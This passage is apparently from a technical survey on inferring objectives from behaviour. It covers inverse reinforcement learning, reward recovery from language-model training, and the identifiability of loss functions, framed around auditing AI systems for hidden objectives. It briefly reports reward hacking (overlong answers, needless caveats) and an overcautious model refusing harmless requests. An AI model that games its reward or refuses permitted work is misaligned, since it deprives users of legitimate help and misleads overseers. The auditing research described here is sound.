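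An analyst can allow for this by replacing the noisy optimizer with a planner that has a specific flaw, such as a short horizon or an out-of-date map, and then looking for the reward that would make this planner behave as the robot did. If the robot plans one street ahead, the analyst can infer from its choice that it values the near parcel, but can't infer anything about how it values the far one.

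Moving both parcels to the next street would help distinguish these explanations. If the robot then takes the parcel worth 3, it had no special preference for the other one, and either planned too short a route or discounted distant rewards too heavily. Without such an experiment, the analyst must assume a particular flaw, because many combinations of flaw and reward would produce the same route.

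The observer can have similar problems. Arora and Doshi (2018) survey versions of IRL for observers who can't see all of the behaviour or don't know exactly how the agent's actions change its surroundings.

### The reward implied by a change in probabilities

Language models also make sequences of decisions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Adding the token produces the next state, so the analyst knows exactly how actions change states and lacks only the reward.

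Developers often supply a reward through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which response people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty matters because the reward model's scores become unreliable for responses unlike those it was trained on.

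Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model, or *base model*, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability after training. For each prompt, training tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, while making the probabilities add up to 1, gives

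$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. Anyone who can see both models' probabilities can therefore work out how much more reward one response earned than another, up to the factor $\beta$.

The noisy-choice model was an assumption about how the robot makes mistakes, but here it follows from the training objective. If the base model gave every response the same probability, the trained model would follow the noisy-choice formula exactly, with the size of the penalty as its noise scale.

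Recovering the reward requires comparing the trained model with the base model. Suppose training raises the probability of response A from 1% to 20% and lowers that of response C from 40% to 30%. C is still more common, but training multiplied A's probability by 20 and C's by 0.75, so A's reward must have been higher than C's by about $3.3\beta$. An observer who saw only the trained model would probably have guessed that C had the higher reward.

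Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to train language models on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. They also proved that adding any amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which trained model is best. The formula can therefore compare the rewards of two answers only when they respond to the same prompt.

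*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) applies the same result to training that gives a model a fixed reward $R$ for choosing an answer that a hint in the prompt suggests. The best policy adds $R/\beta$ to that answer's log-odds. With $R = 1$ and a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.5$, the answer's probability would rise from 50% to 88%. The base model may already follow hints to some extent, so comparing the trained model's answers with and without the hint would not isolate the effect of training. The analyst has to compare the base and trained models' answers when both are given the same hint.

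The formula is exact only if training reaches the best possible policy, and real training usually stops before that. It also gives a reward for any two models, even if nobody trained one from the other. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses it to compare Google's Gemma with Meta's Llama, by calculating the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. No such training took place, so the reward only describes how the two models differ.

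Very unlikely tokens distort this comparison. If one model gives a token a chance of one in a billion and the other gives it one in ten million, the log ratio is 4.6, the same as for a rise from 0.9% to 90%. Neither model is likely to produce the token, yet it would look like one of the most strongly rewarded. The researchers had to reweight the scores to make them usable.

### Recovering a reward that researchers installed

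Calculating the log ratio requires the models' probabilities, which outsiders often can't see. Several research teams have instead tried to recover rewards from samples of text. They start by training a model on a known reward, so that they can compare the recovered reward with it.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained both models to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier's scores as the reward. They then fitted a new reward to score non-toxic text higher than toxic text, with a heavier penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way round. The new reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of the text.

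The fitted rewards correctly classified 84% of 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. Both did slightly better than the original reward. The fitted rewards therefore detect toxicity well, but they aren't exact copies of the original, because an exact copy would have the same accuracy. An auditor trying to find out what a model was trained on would want the original's mistakes reproduced too.

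The larger model is also a weak test because training barely changed it, reducing its share of toxic outputs only from 23.7% to 22.2%. The fitting procedure used sentences that already had toxicity labels, so some of its accuracy may have come from the labels instead of the model's behaviour. But the behaviour mattered in some cases, since accuracy fell to 50% when the smaller model's reinforcement learning had gone badly.

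Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting and found that different versions could classify equally well. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others gave non-toxic sentences large bonuses. Part of this difference is harmless, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect what a model learns. The researchers consider the variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but an auditor can't choose that way.

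### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, kept track of this ambiguity by applying Bayesian IRL to language models. They again used a toxicity classifier as the known reward, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt in a large set, they generated one continuation of about 20 tokens from the base model and another from the trained model. They treated every pair as a noisy choice in favour of the trained model's continuation.

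The reward was again a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal representation. The method started with a wide range of possible weights and narrowed it over five rounds, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next. Bou and colleagues measured the narrowing with the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls as the volume of plausible weights shrinks.

For Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, the final reward was higher for the trained model's continuation in 75% of pairs. It separated toxic from non-toxic text with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 77% and 0.92. When the known reward was a model of helpfulness, they were about 73% and 0.70 for both sizes. The percentages are hard to interpret because a toxicity reward doesn't distinguish the two models' continuations when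 both are harmless.

Bou and colleagues also compared the five-round method with a single round. The log-determinant was −196 after one round and −897 after five, which they interpret as a dramatic reduction in ambiguity. But the share of pairs ranked correctly fell from 76.0% to 75.2%, while the separation of toxic from non-toxic text improved from 0.80 to 0.83.

The change in the log-determinant looks large because it sums small changes over many weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents each token with 2,048 numbers. If the reward has one weight for each of them, the typical uncertainty about a weight was only about 16% smaller after five rounds. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior whether the data came in one batch or five. If both versions used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from approximations in the calculation, not from evidence.

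The posterior can also narrow around the wrong reward, as it did with the three candidate gaps. If most of the toxic continuations contain swear words, a reward that penalizes swearing will fit almost as well as one that penalizes toxicity. More pairs of the same kind will narrow the posterior further without helping to distinguish these two rewards.

The method passes one of its checks almost automatically. The uncertainty about a text's reward correlated at 0.989 with how unusual the text was compared with the training data. When the reward is a weighted sum, unusual texts have larger numbers in their representation, and these multiply the uncertainty about the weights.

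In a more informative check, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether they could detect this from the resulting texts. The method's uncertainty identified these texts with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

They also used the recovered rewards to retrain the base model. The reward from the first round produced a model that avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did, and the text stayed fluent. Retraining gives better evidence about a recovered reward than classification accuracy does, because a model in training will exploit flaws in the reward that ordinary examples don't expose.

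### Learning from the fitted reward's failures

In *Learning from Failures*, the same research group (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on difficult pairs, a method they call failure-aware IRL. A "failure" is a pair for which the fitted reward scores the base model's text higher, or scores the two texts almost equally. It isn't a mistake by the language model, so the method doesn't infer an objective from a system's errors the way economists do.

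The method fits an ordinary reward to all the pairs and a correction to the failures alone, where it requires a larger difference in reward between the two texts. It can identify failures by a small or negative gap in the fitted reward and, if toxicity labels are available, by texts whose reward has the wrong sign.

Patel and colleagues generated 20,000 pairs of texts from each of several small models, again with a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They compared two ordinary kinds of IRL, max-margin and max-entropy, with failure-aware versions of each. Max-margin IRL requires a minimum gap between the rewards of the two texts, while max-entropy IRL uses the noisy-choice model. The table shows their results for a model with 410 million parameters.

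| Method | How it finds failures | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin IRL | Not used | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Max-entropy IRL | Not used | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware max-margin | Toxicity labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware max-entropy | Toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware max-margin | Small gaps | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware max-entropy | Small gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

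F1 and AUC measure how well the reward classifies text, and higher is better. STARC measures how far the recovered reward is from the true one after putting both on the same scale, so lower is better. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for an exact opposite. Two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would be about 1.4 apart.

The versions that look for small gaps have the highest F1 scores, but they recover the true reward less accurately than ordinary IRL. Patel and colleagues write that this kind of failure-aware IRL has the lowest STARC error, but their own table contradicts this. The versions that got closer to the true reward used toxicity labels, and an auditor who didn't know the objective wouldn't know which labels to use.

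Their theoretical argument has a similar weakness. They prove that the extra requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit, and conclude that this makes the recovered reward less ambiguous, but they don't prove that the true reward stays in the set. Language models produce text partly at random, so the trained model will sometimes write something more toxic than the base model did. The true reward scores that text lower, but the method requires it to score higher. In such cases, the stricter requirement works against the true reward, which may be why the STARC results got worse.

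The recovered rewards were still useful. When Patel and colleagues retrained a base model with the failure-aware reward, its toxicity rate fell to about 6%, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the true reward. Of 10,000 online comments, only the failure-aware reward was right on 1,001, and only the ordinary one was right on 457. The failure-aware reward is therefore a better toxicity filter, but a developer could get a good filter without discovering what the original model was trained on.

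### Contrastive IRL

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model and a wider range of known rewards. Its method, contrastive IRL, recovers a reward by learning to pick out the trained model's responses. For each prompt, it mixes one response from the trained model with four from the base model. It trains a separate neural network to score the responses so that the trained model's gets the highest score. The noisy-choice formula, with a noise scale of 1, turns the scores into probabilities.

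A response that is common in both models doesn't help identify which one produced it. The best score is therefore the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. The network learns this score from samples alone, without the models' probabilities or any record of their training.

Beigi and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B on five existing reward models, then tried to recover each reward from 50,000 pairs of responses. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. Both rewards scored the same response higher in 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons, and the top tenths of responses under each overlapped by 89% to 93%. These comparisons are more direct than those in the toxicity studies, since they measure agreement with the true reward instead of success at detecting toxic text.

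They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 compared these models' responses with the originals' and preferred the new ones 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This match is limited evidence about the reward because, as Abbeel and Ng had found with their expert, a copy can behave almost identically even if nobody has identified the reward. Rafailov and colleagues' training method did slightly better on the same test, at 49.6% against an average of 48.1%, without recovering a separate reward.

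Beigi and colleagues then broke the recovered reward into thousands of simpler features, each of which adds to or subtracts from the score. They looked for features that were unusually active in known cases of *reward hacking*, another name for specification gaming. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition and needless caveats. This analysis may be the most useful part of their work for an auditor.

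They could then penalize the features and see whether the behaviour changed. In a model that had become overcautious, this reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and slightly increased refusals of harmful ones. Such an intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation that the features contributed to the behaviour. But finding the features required about 100 to 500 examples of the hacking, so the method works best for problems that someone has already noticed.

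### Using these methods without knowing the answer

In all these tests, the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do. Bou et al. and Patel et al. used prompts likely to produce toxic text because their rewards measured toxicity. An auditor who suspected that a chatbot favoured its developer's products would learn nothing from those prompts. Exercises in which auditors look for an objective hidden by others are a harder test, because the auditors have to work out where to look.

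The comparison with a base model also limits what these methods can find. Outsiders often can't make the comparison because companies often don't release the base model. Even with both models, the comparison recovers only what changed between them. If the base model already flattered its users and later training didn't change that, the recovered reward will contain nothing about flattery. The recovered reward is therefore closer to the training objective for one stage of development than to the revealed objective of the finished system.

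Most of these studies also treat a whole response as one action with no later consequences, which avoids the problem IRL was meant to solve. This is reasonable for a 20-token continuation, but an agent that spends hours on a programming task makes many decisions whose effects appear much later. If it deletes a file early on, that could be a slip, a sensible step in a long plan, part of a bad plan, or a sign of a different objective. To interpret the deletion, an analyst would need a model of how the agent plans, as with the delivery robot.

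## When do different objectives produce the same errors?

Suppose a screening program flags everyone whose true chance of illness is at least 20%. If it estimates those chances correctly, its threshold implies that it treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.8 divided by 0.2 is 4. But the program could flag the same people if it treated the two errors as equally bad and overestimated the risk. It would then flag anyone it considered at least 50% likely to be ill. If it overestimated the odds of illness by a factor of four, a patient with a true chance of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would seem to have even odds and meet that threshold.

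These two programs flag exactly the same people, so they make exactly the same errors, and checking more patients won't help. Many other combinations fit equally well. Let $k$ be the factor by which a program overstates the odds, and let $C$ be how many times worse it considers a miss than a false alarm. It flags a patient with a true chance $p$ when

$$k\,\frac{p}{1-p} \ge \frac{1}{C}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} \ge \frac{1}{kC}.$$

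A threshold of 20% shows only that $kC=4$. A program would have this threshold if it doubled the odds and treated a miss as twice as bad, or if it halved the odds and treated a miss as eight times as bad.

An auditor could tell the first two programs apart with a question that depends on their beliefs but not on how they weigh the two errors. Asked how many of 100 patients with a true 20% chance of illness are ill, the program with sound beliefs should answer 20, while the one that overstates the odds should answer 50. The auditor could also have the operator instruct both programs to treat the two errors as equally bad. The first should then raise its threshold to 50%, while the second should keep flagging patients whose true chance is 20% or higher.

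Asking what a classifier believes can mislead, because giving one class a weight of 4 in the training loss also makes the classifier report a 50% chance of that class when the true chance is 20%. The class weight causes this error, even though it looks like a false belief.

An objective is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would rule out every other objective, except those that always lead to the same behaviour. The objective here is not identifiable from flagging decisions, even with an unlimited number of them.

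### Two ways for a loss function to stay hidden

Different objectives can produce the same errors even when the analyst knows exactly what the forecaster believed. In *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012) consider an analyst who sees an endless series of forecasts, along with the probabilities behind each one, from a forecaster that always minimizes its expected loss. The analyst can still fail to identify the loss function, either because the cases don't vary enough or because two loss functions lead to the same forecast in every case.

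Different objectives can produce the same errors when the cases vary too little. Suppose two programs flag patients for treatment, one when the chance of illness exceeds 20% and the other when it exceeds 30%. They make different decisions only for patients whose chance lies between those figures, so if there are no such patients, their errors can't be used to tell them apart.

Different objectives can also produce the same errors in forecasts of a quantity. The best forecast is the mean under squared loss and the median under absolute loss, which grows in proportion to the error. The mean and median are equal when the probabilities are symmetric, so only asymmetric cases can reveal which loss the forecaster uses. For example, if a repair has a 60% chance of costing nothing and a 40% chance of costing 1,000 euros, the best forecast is 400 euros under squared loss and zero under absolute loss.

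More variation doesn't help when two loss functions always agree. Savage's result showed that many different losses make the mean the best forecast, and there is a similar family for the median and every other quantile. For any continuous, strictly increasing function $h$, the $\alpha$-quantile minimizes the expected value of

$$L(f,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,[h(y)-h(f)] & \text{if } f < y \\ (1-\alpha)\,[h(f)-h(y)] & \text{if } f \ge y. \end{cases}$$

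This works because $h$ stretches the scale without changing the order of the values, so the same value still has probability $\alpha$ below it. The losses for individual errors can change a lot, though. Take $\alpha=0.5$ and an actual value of 10. If $h(y)=y^2$, a forecast of 12 has a loss of 22 and a forecast of 8 has a loss of 18. If $h(y)=\log y$, the losses are about 0.09 and 0.11. The first objective penalizes the over-prediction about 1.2 times as much as the under-prediction, and the second does the reverse, but a forecaster optimizing either one always reports the median.

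This ambiguity affects published estimates. In *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019) re-examined the IMF's current-year budget forecasts for France, where Elliott and colleagues had found little sign of asymmetry. They set $h(y)=y^b$ for positive values, with the mirror image for negative ones, and estimated $\alpha$ for five values of $b$. The estimates ran from 0.33 to 0.46, and none differed significantly from 0.5 at the 5% level.

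The estimate suggests a roughly symmetric loss if $b=1$, as Elliott and colleagues assumed, but not for other values of $b$. Suppose the actual figure is 1. If $b=2$, the estimated $\alpha$ of 0.40 means that a forecast of 2 produces 4.5 times the loss of a forecast of 0. If $b=0.5$, the estimated $\alpha$ of 0.46 means that a forecast of 0 produces about twice the loss of a forecast of 2. Elliott and colleagues rule out these alternatives by assuming that the loss depends only on the error and not on the level of the deficit. That assumption may well be reasonable for budgets, but Lieli and colleagues complain that applied studies rarely argue for it.

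### Most loss functions are recoverable in principle

These ties are rare in a mathematical sense. Lieli and Stinchcombe studied all continuous loss functions that are zero for a correct forecast and positive otherwise. They proved that, outside a "tiny" set of exceptions, two such functions lead to the same forecasts in every situation only if one is a constant multiple of the other.

The exceptions are a tiny set, roughly as whole numbers are a tiny part of the number line, but economists do use them. One is asymmetric absolute loss, the $p=1$ case in Elliott and colleagues' family of loss functions.

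To be sure of recovering any loss function outside the exceptions, the analyst needs to see the forecaster face almost every possible pattern of uncertainty. The analyst also needs to see cases where some outcomes are impossible and the forecaster has to choose among the rest.

Limiting a system's possible answers can reveal differences between objectives that otherwise produce the same answers. Suppose two forecasters predict a variable that is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. One minimizes expected squared loss, and the other minimizes the expected exponential loss built from Savage's formula with $\varphi(y)=e^y$. When the chance of rain is 55%, both report 0.55. If they have to answer 0 or 1, the first answers 1 because its threshold is 50%, and the second answers 0 because its threshold is about 58%.

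Lieli and colleagues prove that restricted forecasts, such as a stock analyst's recommendation to buy, hold or sell, can distinguish any two losses for which the mean is the optimal forecast, unless one loss is a multiple of the other. For losses in the quantile family, restricted forecasts add no information, because $h$ cancels out of the threshold. An auditor can get something similar to a restricted forecast by asking a system for a decision as well as an estimate.

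In practice, the analyst also rarely knows everything the decision maker knew. For yes-or-no decisions, Lieli and Stinchcombe derive limits on the threshold that hold even without that knowledge. Suppose a doctor sees signs that aren't in the patients' records. Of 100 patients with chest pain, 30 are ill and the doctor treats 75. At most 30 of those 75 can be ill, so their average risk is at most 40%, and the doctor's threshold can't be higher than that. Of 100 patients with fatigue, 10 are ill and the doctor treats 2. At least 8 of the 98 untreated patients must be ill, so their average risk is at least 8.2%, which is the lower limit on the threshold.

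Together, the two groups imply that the doctor treats a miss as between 1.5 and about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. The range is wide, but we can derive it without knowing what the doctor saw. We do have to assume that the doctor's risk estimates are right on average.

### Why uncertain cases reveal more

An analyst can locate a threshold more precisely when more decisions fall near it. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies this for yes-or-no decisions, assuming that the decision maker and the analyst both know the true probabilities.

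Laidlaw and Russell give the example of deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, whatever they think about freedom and public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities may decide differently. Laidlaw and Russell prove that when every case is clear-cut, no method can reliably infer how the decision-maker weighs one kind of error against the other, however many decisions it observes.

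When some cases are uncertain, the analyst can look for the threshold probability at which the decisions switch. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable error in estimating the threshold, and let $d$ be the minimum density of cases near the threshold. A random case then has a chance of at least $d\varepsilon$ of falling within $\varepsilon$ above the threshold, and at least the same chance of falling within $\varepsilon$ below it. Once there is a case in each range, the estimate can't be off by more than $\varepsilon$.

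The chance that $m$ cases all miss one of the ranges is at most $(1-d\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-d\varepsilon m}$. Doubling this covers both ranges. To keep the chance of failure below $\delta$, the analyst therefore needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{d\,\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the analyst wants to be within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, then $d=1$ and 185 decisions are enough. If cases near the threshold are only a tenth as common, the analyst needs 1,845. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

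Even 2 points can matter a great deal when the threshold is low. An estimate of 10%, give or take 2 points, means the decision maker treats a miss as anywhere from 7.3 to 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. An auditor who can choose the test cases should therefore put most of them near the suspected threshold, because easy cases help measure accuracy but reveal little about how the decision maker weighs misses against false alarms.

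The formula assumes a perfect decision maker. Laidlaw and Russell extend it to two kinds of imperfect decision maker, using the example of an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. In the simpler case, the analyst knows that the doctor uses only blood pressure and heart rate. The analyst can then calculate each patient's risk from those two measurements and look for the threshold as before. This takes about as many decisions as it does for a perfect decision maker.

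The inferred objective can change considerably depending on whether we use the full record or only the information the doctor used. Suppose the doctor sends a patient home after considering only blood pressure and heart rate, which imply a 15% chance of a heart attack, while the full record implies 60%. Using the full record, we would infer that the doctor treats a miss as at most two-thirds as bad as a false alarm. Using only blood pressure and heart rate raises that upper limit to about 5.7 times as bad.

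In the harder case, the analyst doesn't know which information the doctor ignores and has to infer that too. This is possible under some further conditions, but halving the error in the estimate can now take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. If the analyst assumes only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, even unlimited data wouldn't identify the doctor's threshold, because different thresholds can lead to almost equally good decisions.

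None of this solves the problem of the two screening programs, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the decision maker's probabilities are correct. If a program overstated the odds fourfold, their method would still give a threshold of 20% and, with enough data, a tiny margin of error.

The same problem affects their proposal to detect unfair treatment by comparing thresholds between groups. Suppose a doctor treats insured patients when their risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, but uninsured patients only when it is at least 20%. The doctor may care less about missing a heart attack in an uninsured patient, or may underestimate those patients' odds of having one by a factor of 2.25.

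### The same choices from opposite goals

So far, each decision maker has tried to get what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption too. It divides an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The analyst observes only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

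Suppose a program that moderates an online forum always removes insults and leaves jokes alone. Let $R$ be a reward of 1 for each of these actions and −1 for the opposite ones. At least three explanations fit this behavior.

| Reward | Planner | Insults | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | Chooses the action with the highest reward | Removes | Leaves |
| $-R$ | Chooses the action with the lowest reward | Removes | Leaves |
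| 0 for everything | Follows a fixed rule and ignores the reward | Removes | Leaves |

The first program optimizes for a civil forum, the second optimizes for an abusive one but does so very badly, and the third has no objective. Running them on other forums wouldn't distinguish them, because all three would still make the same choices. If the analyst assumes nothing about the planner, any reward fits any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores its reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

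Opposite goals can also lead to the same choice when they are paired with different beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand, instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence.

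### Why simplicity does not settle it

Preferring the simplest explanation barely helps to choose between the two forum programs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Turning the first forum program into the second takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one in the planner, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

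The fixed-rule explanation, which gives the agent no preferences, is about as short as an explanation can be. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, so together they can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The fixed-rule explanation consists of that description and a reward of zero. Another very short explanation gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.

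A realistic explanation of human behaviour is probably longer than the wrong ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong ones. The realistic explanation would have to describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to influence what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Behaviour alone doesn't supply all of this information, because people disagree about which choices are mistakes. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't fix the problem.

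Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer for people, and they support this with informal arguments. The conjecture may not hold for machines. If a chess program searches for winning moves, the shortest description of its play may well be a search and a goal, so the true explanation would be about as short as any other. But simplicity still wouldn't favour that explanation over one in which the program's goal is to lose and it always picks the move it rates worst for that goal.

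### What each behavioural model leaves open

Most researchers avoid this problem by assuming a particular planner, such as perfect optimization or the noisy-choice model. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly which differences between rewards remain undetectable under each assumption, even with unlimited data. They let the reward depend on the current state $s$, the action and the next state $s'$.

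If the agent optimizes perfectly, its behaviour reveals at most which actions are best in each state. Any reward that keeps the same actions best will fit, so the analyst learns little about how bad each mistake would have been. The noisy-choice model rules out many more rewards, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is. If the analyst knows the noise scale, the rewards that still fit can differ in only two ways.

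One case is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ is some function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. What the agent gains on entering a state, it gives back on leaving. Over a whole route, everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started, so no route gains an advantage over any other.

Different objectives can also produce the same errors when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose action A leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 5 in both states has the same average as a reward of 10 in X and 0 in Y. An agent that maximizes its average total reward will behave the same way under either.

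Neither difference matters while the agent's environment stays the same. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when the only differences between them are these two and scaling by a positive constant.

A change in the environment can make the second difference affect behaviour. Suppose action B always earns 3 and action A earns 5 on average under either reward, so the agent prefers A. If A then starts leading to Y every time, the agent with a reward of 5 in both states should still choose A, while the agent with a reward of 0 in Y should switch to B. We could not have predicted which would happen from any amount of earlier behaviour.

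Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment, rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly can imply almost anything about what the agent will prefer there. An auditor who tests a system in a simulation could face this problem if the real environment works differently. This kind of ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action, and not on the next state.

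### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

Those results assume that the analyst has the right behavioural model. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded that very mild errors in this model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

A small glitch can distort what rare mistakes imply about an agent's objective. Suppose an agent follows the noisy-choice model with a noise scale of 1. It makes mistake B once in 1,000 decisions and mistake C once in a million, which implies that it values B about 6.9 less than the best option and C about 13.8 less. If a glitch also makes it choose B or C at random once in every 500 decisions, an analyst who doesn't know about the glitch will infer differences of about 6.2 for B and 6.9 for C. The glitch affects only 0.2% of decisions, but it makes C look barely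 worse than B when C is actually twice as bad.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can similarly distort the inferred rewards. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.90 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another reward 20 steps later, the later reward must be about 8.2. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will estimate it as about 2.8.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they prove a negative result for agents that choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed actions, someone could construct an agent that is almost indistinguishable from the assumed model but leads the analyst to infer a badly wrong reward. However, this agent has to deviate from the model at precisely the actions the analyst observed, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

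They then prove a positive result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition rules out agents that respond to a higher reward for chocolate by switching to vanilla. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that define the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the analyst's estimate of them, and $D$ the average KL divergence between the agent's behaviour and the model. Then

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

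where a larger $c$ means that behaviour is more informative about the reward. A better behavioural model therefore lowers the limit on the error in proportion. In simple grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with both simulated biases and data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

The limit isn't much help with rare mistakes, and auditors often care most about mistakes that are rare and serious. With two options and the noisy-choice formula, $c$ is at most $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the less likely option. For a mistake that happens once in 1,000 decisions, $2/c$ is therefore at least 2,000, so even a tiny $D$ allows a large error.

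Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by the distance between two sets of numbers, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same outcome are very close together but lead to opposite behaviour. They add that Hong and colleagues assume exactly one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice.

The two conclusions are compatible, since one concerns what can go wrong and the other rests partly on what happened in a few simple tasks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the optimistic view some further support. It mentions experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of people's biases caused large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them. Skalse and Abate still think no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate outside very narrow settings.

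### When partial knowledge is enough

An auditor often doesn't need to know the exact objective. As Skalse and colleagues point out, ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the auditor's question. The doctor who treats a miss as between 1.5 and 11 times as bad as a false alarm doesn't consider false alarms worse, and that may be all an auditor wants to know. An auditor who wants to predict whom a screening program will flag next month needs only its threshold, provided that the program's beliefs and weighting of errors stay the same.

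The distinction matters more to someone trying to change the program, because correcting the probabilities would fix a program that overstates the odds but not one whose probabilities were already right.

Watching a system in several environments can also narrow the possibilities. In the example with X and Y, seeing what the agent does when A always leads to Y would distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always reduces the ambiguity if each rules out some rewards that the other allows. Most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so a new environment is often more useful than a new kind of data.

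That doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because their perverse agent behaves like the rational one in every environment. They accept that analysts have to assume something about how rational the agent is, but they hope fairly modest assumptions will be enough. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking inside the agent. Reading the procedure Alice follows could show whether she wanted money or Bob's affection, as long as the reader knew what each part stood for.

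With a machine, researchers can make the modest assumption that it pursues its own reward in the same way as one they give it. They could reward the forum program for removing insults and leaving jokes, then for doing the reverse. A rational program would do what earned the reward both times, a perverse one would do the opposite both times, and one that followed a fixed rule wouldn't change. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

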